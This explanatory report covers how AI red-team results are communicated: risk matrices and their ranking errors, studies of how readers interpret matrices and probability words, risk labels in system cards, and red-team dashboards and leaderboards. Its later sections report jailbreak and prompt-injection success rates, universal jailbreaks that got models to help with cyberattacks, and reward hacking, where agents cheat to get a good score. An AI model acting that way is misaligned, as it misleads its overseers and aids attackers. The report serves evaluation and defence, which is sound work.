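This affects which repairs look worthwhile. A repair that reduced the likelihood of the leak from 4.9% to 1.1% would cut the expected loss by $342,000 a year but leave the score at 12. One that reduced the likelihood of forged invoices from 5.1% to 4.9% would cut it by only $2,200 a year, yet the score would fall from 16 to 12 and the office would have no red risks left.

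The office could also lower a score by splitting a risk into parts. Suppose it divides the 3.6% risk of revealing private data into four risks of 0.9% each, for salaries, addresses, medical notes and bank details. Each part scores 2 × 3 = 6, so one yellow risk becomes four green ones, but the total expected loss is still $18,000. A careful team could do this by accident when describing its risks in more detail. To avoid this, the office should group risks that share a cause or a harm before placing them on the matrix, and should record any later split.

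Even the choice of column can be arbitrary when the loss is uncertain. Suppose a leak costs $200,000 in nine cases out of ten and $20m in the tenth. The most common loss belongs in band 3, the average loss of $2.18m in band 4 and the worst case in band 5. With a likelihood in band 3, the same risk could score 9, 12 or 15. The office can avoid some disagreements by deciding in advance which of these losses to use, but any one of them leaves out part of what the office knows about the risk.

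### What a matrix can rank

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) makes the best-known mathematical case against risk matrices. It finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%.

The exact share depends on the matrix and the risks. If risks were spread evenly over the 25 cells of the office's matrix, about 21% of pairs would contain one red and one green risk that the colours were certain to rank correctly. The remaining pairs share a colour, include a yellow risk, or include a risk in the bottom right cell, where the loss band is open-ended and the colours may therefore rank the pair wrongly.

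Cox also set out three rules for avoiding a matrix's worst mistakes. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them. Weak consistency requires every red risk to be larger than every green one. Betweenness means that a small increase in likelihood and loss can't take a risk straight from green to red. Consistent colouring means that risks of equal size should get the same colour, although a grid can achieve this only approximately, and only for red and green.

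Under these rules, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If the green cell is on the left and the red cell on the right, two risks just either side of the edge have almost the same loss, so a green risk near the top of the row is larger than a red risk near the bottom. A three-by-three matrix with evenly spaced scales can satisfy all three rules in only one way, with green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow everywhere else.

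The office's matrix almost satisfies weak consistency. Its red cells start at an expected loss of $25,000, and all but one of its green cells stop at $20,000 or less. The exception is the bottom right cell, for likelihoods under 0.2% and losses over $10m. A 0.1% chance of losing $1bn falls there and gets a green score of 5, although its expected loss is $1m. Yellow is the least bad colour for this cell, because it also includes risks so unlikely that their expected loss is a few dollars, and red would be wrong for those.

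The most serious failure occurs when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worst events are also the rarest. Consider three other risks in the office's matrix:

| Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $300,000 | $6,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 0.5% | $3m | $15,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 0.1% | $30m | $30,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The scores put the risks in exactly the wrong order. The matrix therefore does worse than a coin toss, which would order about half of the pairs correctly. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Eight to Late notes that negative correlation between likelihood and severity is common, because many situations combine frequent small losses with rare large ones. AI products probably often fit that pattern. A matrix does better when likelihood and severity rise together, since the largest risks are then high on both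 axes.

The matrix's order is harder to defend if expected loss is the wrong standard for ruinous losses. A company that could not survive a $30m loss might reasonably worry about it more than the expected loss of $30,000 suggests, but the matrix ranks that loss last.

### Arbitrary scores

Part of the error comes from multiplying the band numbers. According to Jensen and colleagues, multiplication assumes that the bands increase in roughly equal steps, while addition assumes that each band is about ten times the one below. The office's likelihood bands grow about fivefold and its loss bands tenfold, so addition would suit them better. The three risks in the last table would then all score 6. A tie doesn't rank the risks, but it is better than ranking them in the wrong order. But addition doesn't fix errors at the band edges, so the leaked file would score 7 and the forged invoices 8.

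Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel showed that the direction of the numbering can also change the ranking. They examined 30 oil and gas papers that promoted risk matrices and found that 25 gave worse categories higher numbers, while five gave them lower numbers. If the office numbered its bands from 5 for the mildest down to 1 for the worst, the three risks would still score 9, 8 and 5, but the lowest score would now have the highest priority. That would reverse the ranking, which in this case happens to correct it.

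They also found that small changes to the bands can change priorities greatly. If the office moved the edge between its third and fourth likelihood bands from 5% to 5.5%, the invoices would fall to 12 and tie with the leaked file. If it moved the edge to 4.5%, the file would rise to 16 and tie with the invoices. JPT reports that there are no well-established rules for choosing the bands, so neither edge is more correct than 5%.

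The engineers also used the "lie factor", a measure of how far a graphic distorts the differences in its data, to criticise matrices. In the office's matrix, each step to the right represents roughly a tenfold larger loss. The first step in the bottom row doubles the score from 1 to 2, but the last step in the row for 5–25% raises it by only a quarter, from 16 to 20. Because the distortion varies across the grid, readers can't correct for it as they could with an ordinary logarithmic chart.

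*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems that arise at stages from choosing the factors to making the final decision. Several come from treating ranks as quantities, the same mistake as adding up points for severity grades. Krisper also notes that people avoid the ends of a scale, and that a single cell doesn't show how confident the assessor was.

Krisper applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks, an example he takes from Cox. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the ten-pound spill gets the higher risk rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Developers could make the same mistake by rating an assistant's occasional leak of a whole address list above frequent leaks of single addresses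 that add up to more.

Krisper concludes that organisations should use quantitative methods wherever possible, but he acknowledges that any method can omit an important factor and that assessors may wait years to learn whether their estimates were right.

### Reasons to keep the matrix

Cox wrote that risk matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded ...". For the payroll office, that would mean publishing its bands, its colour boundaries and the estimates behind each score.

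Other defenders value the discussion more than the rating. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, promotes discussion and directs attention to the highest priorities. In a meeting about the payroll file, the office might learn that the security team expects four attacks a year and the finance team expects forty, which would be useful even if nobody used the resulting score.

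In their review of methods that AI companies could borrow from other industries, Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommended" risk matrices because matrices help people compare and prioritise risks. They also advised companies to combine several methods, and warned that the ones they reviewed would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks.

There is little evidence for these benefits. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could not find a published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions. Jensen and colleagues cite a small experiment in which students used a five-by-five matrix to rate photographs of three public places with dangerous drops. The students rated them inaccurately and inconsistently, although they had received only basic instruction. Krisper adds that discussing risks can feel like an achievement whether or not it reduces them. Talbot's argument is plausible, but it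 supports holding the meeting more than ranking risks by multiplying two band numbers.

Good design reduces some of the errors. Jensen and colleagues recommend a written description of every category and no more bands than users can reliably tell apart. They cite several experts who advise separate matrices for different kinds of harm, such as injuries and financial losses. They also warn against letting a cell's colour decide whether a risk is acceptable, since the people placing the risks may not know what a repair would cost. These rules would make the office's matrix clearer, but its band edges would still put the invoices above the payroll file.

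### A matrix for catastrophic AI risks

The office's top band starts at $10m, which would be far too low for a developer worried about pandemics or wars. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a much larger scale in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapted techniques from nuclear power and aerospace and have released their method as a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing when they described it.

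Assessors describe how a system's abilities could lead to harm, estimate the probability of each step and write down their evidence and assumptions. In a simplified example,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Red-team results can inform some of these estimates. The researchers also tell assessors to consider how often each step could occur during the period, which the office's formula represents as the number of attempts.

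The assessors then choose one of nine likelihood levels, most of them a factor of ten apart, and one of six severity levels. The severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other harms such as financial damage and unemployment. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Such wide bands make sense when nobody can give a precise probability for an event that has never happened, but they cause extreme range compression. Level 4 includes both a 1% chance of one death (0.01 expected deaths) and an almost 1 in 10,000 chance of almost 3.5 million deaths (about 350 expected deaths), which is a 35,000-fold range. The levels also overlap, since a risk at level 3 can have about 4 expected deaths, 400 times as many as the smallest risk at level 4.

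The researchers' two explanations of likelihood also conflict. In the body of the paper, likelihood is the probability that harm occurs during the assessment period, such as one year. In an appendix, they explain "1 in 10" as one success in ten attempts. This again confuses success rate with likelihood, which can move a risk by several levels. Judged by success rate alone, an attack that succeeds once in 10,000 independent attempts would be on the border between likelihood levels 4 and 5. If attackers made 10,000 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, which is level 8.

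The tables also need corrections. No likelihood level covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. The fourth severity level starts at 12 million people out of work for at least a year, but the fifth, which should be worse, starts at only 15,000. Assessors would need to correct that entry before using the unemployment column.

For each area, the final report card gives the highest risk level that assessors found. If they still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the highest estimate stands. With a maximum, unlike an average, many small risks can't dilute one grave risk. But a system with thirty risks at level 6 gets the same maximum as a system with one. Splitting a risk into separate scenarios can also lower the result. A 1 in 50 chance of 1,000 deaths is level 6, but ten separate 1 in 500 chances of 1,000 deaths are each level 5. The method also produces a matrix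 that counts the scenarios in each cell, which readers should check alongside the maximum.

The payroll office couldn't use this scale for its own decision, because the lowest severity level starts at $10m of damage and the $9m leak would fall below it.

### Alternatives to the matrix

The office could keep its numerical estimates and leave out the bands. It could draw each risk as a rectangle covering the plausible range of likelihood and loss, on a chart with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. Points with the same expected loss lie on a straight diagonal line on this chart. The diagonals would show readers that the leaked file is a larger risk than the forged invoices, and the size of each rectangle would show how uncertain the estimates are.

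The office can find the range for the leak by putting ranges into the formula for harm frequency. Suppose it is 90% confident in each of three ranges: 1 to 16 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.5% to 12.5%, and a 25% to 100% chance of harm. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are the same as before: 4 attempts, 2.5% and 50%. If the factors are independent and roughly follow bell curves on that scale, the 90% range for the frequency is about 0.005 to 0.47 leaks a year. This gives a chance of about 0.5% to 37% of at least one leak in a year.

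With a loss between $2m and $40m, the rectangle for the leak would cover eight cells of the original matrix, with scores from 8 to 25. The single score of 12 didn't show this uncertainty. The office's estimate of expected loss was also probably too low, because the average frequency is about 0.125 leaks a year, two and a half times the middle estimate of 0.05. A few very high possible frequencies pull the average up.

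Krisper recommends calculating such results by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from each range. He suggests showing the results as a loss-exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any chosen amount in a year. The table below gives four points on such a curve, based on the office's original single estimates for its four risks and the assumption that the risks are independent.

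| Total loss in a year | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 13.0% |
| $1m | 9.8% |
| $5m | 4.9% |
| $10m | 0.25% |

The office can compare this curve with the losses it is willing to risk. Suppose it will accept no more than a 1% chance of losing over $5m. The current chance is 4.9%, nearly all of it from the payroll file. Preventing the forged invoices would not change that figure, although they ranked highest in the matrix. Splitting a 3.6% risk into four independent risks of 0.9% also has almost no effect, because their combined chance is still 3.55%.

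The curve would be misleading if the risks were connected. One successful attacker might obtain the payroll file and also use it to forge invoices, which would make a loss above $10m more likely than 0.25%. For such cases, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, in which the probability of one event depends on whether others have occurred. The office would then have to estimate how the risks affect each other, and it may have even less evidence for that than for the original likelihoods.

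All of these alternatives need numbers that a red-team campaign doesn't supply, especially the number of attempts. This is a weak reason to prefer the matrix, because the office had to make the same estimates to choose a row. A range at least lets readers see the estimate and challenge it. The office could still use the matrix in a workshop, then rank the risks by their estimated losses and report the ranges.

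A loss-exceedance curve in dollars works poorly for harms without a clear price. The $50,000 for hateful output might cover the office's legal and staff costs, but not the harm to the person the output targeted. The office could draw a separate curve for the number of people harmed, or report the severity grade beside the frequency. Dangerous technical advice would still be missing from every curve until someone estimated how often people would ask for it and how often the assistant would comply.

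## How readers interpret matrices, colours and risk words

The payroll office's matrix will go to managers who did not help build it, and they will have to use it to judge which risks are larger and which repairs help most. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well 2,699 members of the British public could do this, across two randomised online experiments.

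### Comparing risks on a matrix

The experiments used the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, which are the same as the office's. Each band covers probabilities roughly five times as high as the one below, so moving down one row can lower a risk's probability by very different amounts. A drop from 10% to 2% is 8 percentage points, while a drop from 2% to 0.4% is only 1.6.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people looked at one or two imaginary flood risks. Each person saw a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. Eight questions were simple, such as how likely risk A was. Another 18 required comparing risks, such as judging which of two had fallen more in likelihood after a council's flood work.

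In every format, people answered most of the simple questions correctly but fewer than half of the comparison questions. The average comparison score was 7.60 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.21 with text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than text, and its average of 7.75 was about half a question higher.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the labels on the bands. Half of the formats numbered the bands from 1 to 5, and the other half used 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times greater than the one before. They also varied whether the explanation of the bands appeared in a separate key or on the axes (or, for text, in the sentences themselves). These were the average comparison scores out of 18:

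| Labels | Explanation of bands | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the overall average from 7.61 to 10.39, by far the largest effect in either experiment. They made some questions almost trivial, because people could read off the axis how many times more likely one risk was than another. But excluding those questions shrank the effect by only about a sixth.

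The labels also helped people who saw no matrix. Text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.91, about as high as the best matrix, so a manager comparing two risks may do just as well with a few clear sentences. A grid might be more useful for the office's four risks, but participants in the experiments never saw more than two at once.

The shape of the cells mattered much less. In their leaflet about the research, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu contrast 7 correct answers out of 18 for an ordinary matrix with 11 for their redesign, which has both the new labels and growing cells. But an ordinary matrix with the new labels and built-in explanations scored 10.86, so the growing cells account for little of the improvement. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register adopted the growing cells.

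Even with the best design, people got almost four in ten comparisons wrong. None of the designs changed people's priorities. When the same money could lower either the likelihood or the impact of a flood by one band, people in the first experiment chose to lower the impact about 55% of the time, whichever format they saw.

The results may not apply to a security team. People who were already used to risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, and Sutherland and colleagues suggest training such readers before changing the design. The new labels also slightly lowered scores on the simple questions, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar.

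### Colours that change decisions

The matrices in those experiments had no colours, whereas the office's has red, yellow and green cells. In separate experiments, the same research group asked people to choose between ways of reducing a risk, or to say how much they would pay for one. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people were biased towards options that moved a risk from one colour to another. The bias was strongest among people who were good with numbers, who are also the most likely to use a matrix. The leaflet does not give the size of the effect, and the evidence is preliminary.

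In the office's matrix, this bias would lead readers to favour the $2,200 repair, which turns forged invoices from red to yellow, over the $342,000 one, which leaves the payroll file yellow. A finance director's skill with numbers would not protect against the bias and might make it worse.

The leaflet advises against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade, so the office should leave its matrix uncoloured while managers are comparing repairs. Colour is easier to justify once they have agreed on a rule, such as not using the assistant while any risk is red, and want staff to follow it. Even then, the office needs a reason for the boundary that doesn't depend on the colours.

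Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, found evidence that people take darker shades of a single colour to mean more risk. An earlier study found that people underestimated wildfire risk when a display used transparency to show risk levels. If the same happens with a table of red-team coverage, readers may think a pale grey cell means low risk when it means that nobody tested it. This is another reason to write "not tested" in the cell.

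### What "unlikely" means to different people

The office could avoid the grid and write that a leak is "unlikely". The best-known studies of such words concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives each of its probability terms an official numerical range. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked 223 people at an American university to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some people saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed in each sentence. The table below combines the first two groups.

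| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. Part of this confusion may come from double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been", in three of the six sentences that used these terms. Such phrasing would be hard to interpret with any probability word. But readers' estimates for "very likely" were also too close to 50%, and a quarter of readers put that term below 70%.

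Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a larger test with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how much each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official range. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% when the sentence gave the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, and a pop-up definition to 40%. About half of the people offered the table never opened it.

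Their measure penalised readers who gave a narrower range than the official one. For example, someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without this penalty. The overlap rose to 51% for words alone and 82% when the ranges were printed in brackets, so the advantage of printing the numbers did not depend on the original measure.

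Descriptions of AI harms mostly need words for low probabilities, which readers seem to find harder to interpret than words for high ones. In Wintle and colleagues' study, people's estimates for "unlikely" varied considerably more than their estimates for "likely". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. If the office used "rare" for its lowest band, which covers probabilities under 0.2%, a reader who took it to mean 10% would overestimate the risk at least fiftyfold.

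Official scales also define the same words differently. "Likely" means 55–80% in US intelligence reports, but *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the IPCC. A developer who borrows one of these scales has to print its numeric ranges, because an experienced reader may know a different scale.

The way a probability is written also affects how people judge it. Pighin (2023) found that people were less willing to accept a gamble when its chance of loss was written as "1 in X", such as "1 in 20", than when the same chance was written with a larger numerator, such as "5 in 100". The effect disappeared when one option was clearly better value. A report that writes one risk as "1 in 20" and another as "5 in 100" could still make the first look worse. Sutherland and colleagues switched to a fixed denominator in their second experiment, writing "5–25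 in 500", because people often misjudge which of two "1 in X" risks is larger.

### Risk words in system cards

A system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model, may sum up months of work in one or two risk words. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low" given its current safeguards. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated Claude Fable 5, the more capable model used for comparison, as "very low alignment risk". Alignment risk is, roughly, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

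The May rating summed up tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, whereas the July rating covered alignment alone. Someone who read only the labels might miss this difference and think that the risk had fallen.

Risk can also rise while the label stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 was also rated very low, but higher than models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier models, and Anthropic had called its overall risk "Very low but not negligible" in a report on sabotage.

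The comparison with earlier models is more informative than the label, but it doesn't show how much the risk rose. If "very low" meant a yearly probability under 0.2%, the risk could rise from 0.001% to 0.19% without the label changing.

A label can also change because the developer has redefined it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic raised one of its capability thresholds while describing the change as a clarification. Readers could learn that Opus 4.8 fell short of the new threshold, but not whether it would have reached the old one. Similarly, if a developer's next card moved from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether the risk had risen or the developer had redefined the labels unless the card rated both models under both definitions.

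"High" and "Critical" are also ambiguous because they can refer to severity, likelihood or capability. The emailed file was critical in severity. A developer who calls a model's hacking ability critical is describing what the model could do, not how likely someone is to use it to cause harm.

Readers learn even less about probability from the phrase "cannot rule out". After 40 goals with no successful attacks, the campaign's testers cannot rule out a 7% success rate for dangerous technical advice, but they may think the true rate is close to zero. Similarly, a developer who cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level might think this is probable or merely conceivable. Being unable to rule out a risk can be a good reason for precautions, but readers also need the developer's best estimate of its probability, or a statement that the developer has none.

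The experiments on probability words used sentences about climate, intelligence and health, so applying their findings to system cards is an extrapolation. "Very low risk" probably leaves more room for disagreement than "very unlikely", because risk combines likelihood and severity. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining the event precisely and printing a numerical range beside the word. For the payroll office, that could be "An outsider is unlikely (1–5%) to obtain the payroll file through the assistant within a year".

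Developers may object that a number looks more exact than the evidence behind it. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider the ambiguity of words a greater danger. A wide range such as 0.01–1% can show that the evidence is weak. Developers may also come to accept numbers with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that began printing numbers beside its probability words in 2004. Its analysts resisted at first but got used to them.

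### One row of the matrix, redrawn

Two of the office's risks fall in the matrix row for likelihoods of 1–5%. With the changes that the research supports, that row might look like this:

| Likelihood in a year | 1: under $10,000 | 10: $10,000–100,000 | 100: $100,000–1m | 1,000: $1–10m | 10,000: over $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25: 1–5% (5–25 in 500) | No risk placed here | No risk placed here | Assistant reveals private data to other staff (3.6%, $500,000) | Outsider obtains the payroll file (4.9%, $9m) | No risk placed here |

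The original scores of 9 and 12 made the leaked file risk look a third larger than the private data risk. The new column labels suggest a tenfold difference. Based on the estimates in the cells, the expected loss from the leaked file is about 25 times as large.

The strongest evidence is for the likelihood label of 25, which comes from the fivefold scale in the second experiment. The evidence for putting the explanation of each band on the axes is weaker. Scores for both types of matrix were slightly higher with the explanations, but the overall effect was not significant. The case for leaving out colour rests on the group's preliminary findings. Participants in these experiments did not see tenfold labels for financial losses, estimates printed in the cells, or risks from an AI system.

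The new labels could also make one error worse. Forged invoices fall just inside the row above the leaked file, and that row would be labelled 125. A manager who compared only the row labels would think forged invoices were five times as likely as the leaked file. The gap looked much smaller under the old labels, 4 and 3. The estimates therefore need to stay in the cells.

The office could test the design by showing half of its managers the old matrix and the rest the new one. It could then ask both groups whether the repair for the payroll file or the one for the invoices would prevent the larger loss.

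## Dashboards and public leaderboards

The matrix describes the assistant at one moment, but the developer keeps releasing new versions. The payroll office wants to know whether each version is safer than the last and how it compares with the rival. A dashboard is a regularly updated display of several measures, often comparing systems or versions. A public dashboard that ranks systems is usually called a leaderboard.

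### Starting from the decision

A dashboard's designer should start with a decision and include only measures that could change it. For the assistant's developer, the decision is whether the next version can ship. One way to choose measures is to ask what people at the release meeting would do if a number doubled. They would postpone the release if open critical findings doubled, but they would do nothing if the number of attempted attacks doubled, so the dashboard doesn't need to show attempted attacks.

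| Measure | Comparison | Alert level | Link to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open critical findings | Previous version | Any: hold the release | Each finding's record |
| Attack success rate by category, within 1 and 10 attempts | Previous version, same goals | Rise of over 3 points: retest and investigate | Every goal and transcript |
| Ordinary requests completed | Previous version, same requests | Fall of over 2 points: product team reviews | Each failed or refused request |
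| Goals not tested since the last change | Full test plan | Any that the change affects: test before release | Coverage table |

The dashboard also needs a rule for when to update its results. Here, the developer reruns the tests after any change to the model, standing instructions, tools or filters, and shows the date and version beside each result.

Counting working attacks can reward repetition. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four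 set-ups. The researchers think the first tool mostly reworded a few tricks. A dashboard should therefore count distinct techniques or underlying faults instead of successful prompts.

Alert thresholds should account for chance. In a study covered in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco recommends holding a release if success rates for the most effective attacks rise by more than three percentage points. Suppose the assistant's true rate stays at 14% and the developer tests each version on 200 fresh goals. A rise of more than three points will appear by chance about one time in six. Raising the threshold to six points cuts false alarms to about 4%, but the developer would detect a real rise from 14% to 20% only about half the time, compared with 77% at the three-point threshold. If a false alarm requires a day of retesting,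 the three-point threshold is the better choice.

Cisco recommends a manual review when a model's attack success rates for single messages and whole conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models it tested exceeded that limit. The rule is a sensible warning that one test doesn't predict the other. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages (2.7% against 3.6%) but worse in conversations (24.7% against 16.2%). But a model with an 80% attack success rate on both tests wouldn't trigger the review, so developers also need a limit on the rates themselves.

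Finally, every number should link to the transcripts behind it. Palo Alto Networks' *Reports*, the documentation for a commercial red-teaming product, describes a display where users can open an attack and see every response to it. When a reviewer corrects the judge, the exported report keeps both verdicts, the reviewer's identity and the time. However, for scans that use the company's attack library, the table lists only attacks with at least one success. To find successes that the judge missed, reviewers should also check a sample of the other attacks, which the product provides in a separate data file.

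### Tracking versions and ranking systems

An internal dashboard tracks one system over time. The developer can test each version with the same goals and the same judge, compare the results goal by goal, and let engineers read the attacks. A public leaderboard compares systems from different developers, so its operator has to count successes the same way for every system.

A public leaderboard can't link to working attacks on dangerous topics. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, publishes a redacted report on its leaderboard and offers the full version on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Other readers have to trust that someone with access has checked the full report.

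Results from tests without an attack are useful on both dashboards and public leaderboards. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that applies the same criteria to a system's ordinary responses and to its responses under attack. Comparing the two shows whether a system complies with harmful requests only when attacked or even without an attack.

### FAR.AI's price for breaking a model

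FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how much it costs to find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public techniques and tested the combinations on four models. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then the promising ones on 24 and finally 72.

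| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The first two prices are averages over the jailbreaks found. That average can't be computed when no jailbreaks were found, so the researchers used the rule of three. With no successes in 1,000 tests, the share of all possible combinations that work is probably below about 0.3%. An attacker would therefore have to test at least 334 combinations on average. Multiplying 334 by the cost of each test gives a lower bound on the average cost of a jailbreak. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no combination that works.

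An attacker could succeed for less than $14,200. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, about one attacker in four would find a working one within the first 100 tries. The $14,200 bound also depends on how many combinations the researchers tried. Had they tried 10,000 without success, it would have been ten times higher for the same models. The "over a hundredfold" difference in costs that FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore partly reflects the size of the test.

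The bound also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, and say passing their tests doesn't make a model secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which got the model to help with cyberattacks.

The bound may be too high for an attacker who first screens each combination with eight requests instead of always running the full test of 103. The researchers give separate estimates for the two approaches. Screening makes the estimates for Grok and Gemini about 5 to 11 times lower, but the bound is $14,200 either way. By the published formula, screening should lower the bound to roughly a thirteenth for a model that almost never complies. If $14,200 is right for the full test, the bound with screening would be about $1,100.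 The ranking would stay the same, but the gap would be much less than a hundredfold.

The judge's mistakes matter most in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. When people checked a sample of responses, they found that the judge had missed 20 of the 60 harmful biology responses. If it misses a third of successes, a jailbreak that works on every request would average about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge didn't miss every universal biology jailbreak, since the expert's combinations produced ten on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are weaker evidence than they look. Claude and GPT are less of a concern, since people found no harmful responses among 100 from an earlier version of each.

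On a chart, Grok and Gemini should each have a dot at the estimated price. The other two models should each have a hollow marker at the lower bound, with an arrow towards higher prices and the label "none found in 1,000 random combinations", because a solid bar ending at $14,200 would look like a measured price. The price axis should be logarithmic, because the dots for $58 and $278 would almost touch on a linear scale.

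FAR.AI also colours its table by strength, marking costs under $500 as Weak and costs over $5,000 as Strong. Gemini's cyber safeguards are rated Moderate, at $581, if the attacker screens, but Strong, at $6,200, if not. Few readers will notice that the colour depends on this assumption.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a much wider range of behaviour. In early December 2026 it listed 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports from the security firm's own tests. The rates have different units:

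| Test | What the percentage means | A low result | A high result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attackers succeed within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| Reward hacking | Runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Chemical misuse | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% | Gemini 4 Neon, 5.7% |
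| November public competition | Share of attempts that succeed | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score without doing the task. The prompt injection figures and the 62.8% come from iAfrica, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

Nemotron's 94.3% is the success rate within 15 attacks, while its 11.4% is the success rate for single attempts in a different test, so the two figures are compatible. Fakti.bg's press article *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the 94.3% without mentioning the 15 attacks, which makes it sound as if nearly every attack works.

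The early reports also covered different models. Fakti.bg includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 64.7% on prompt injection, while iAfrica gives no figure for it. Both give only one Google result for reward hacking, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker also lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. The tracker's figure for the exact model is therefore more useful to a buyer than a general impression that Google did badly.

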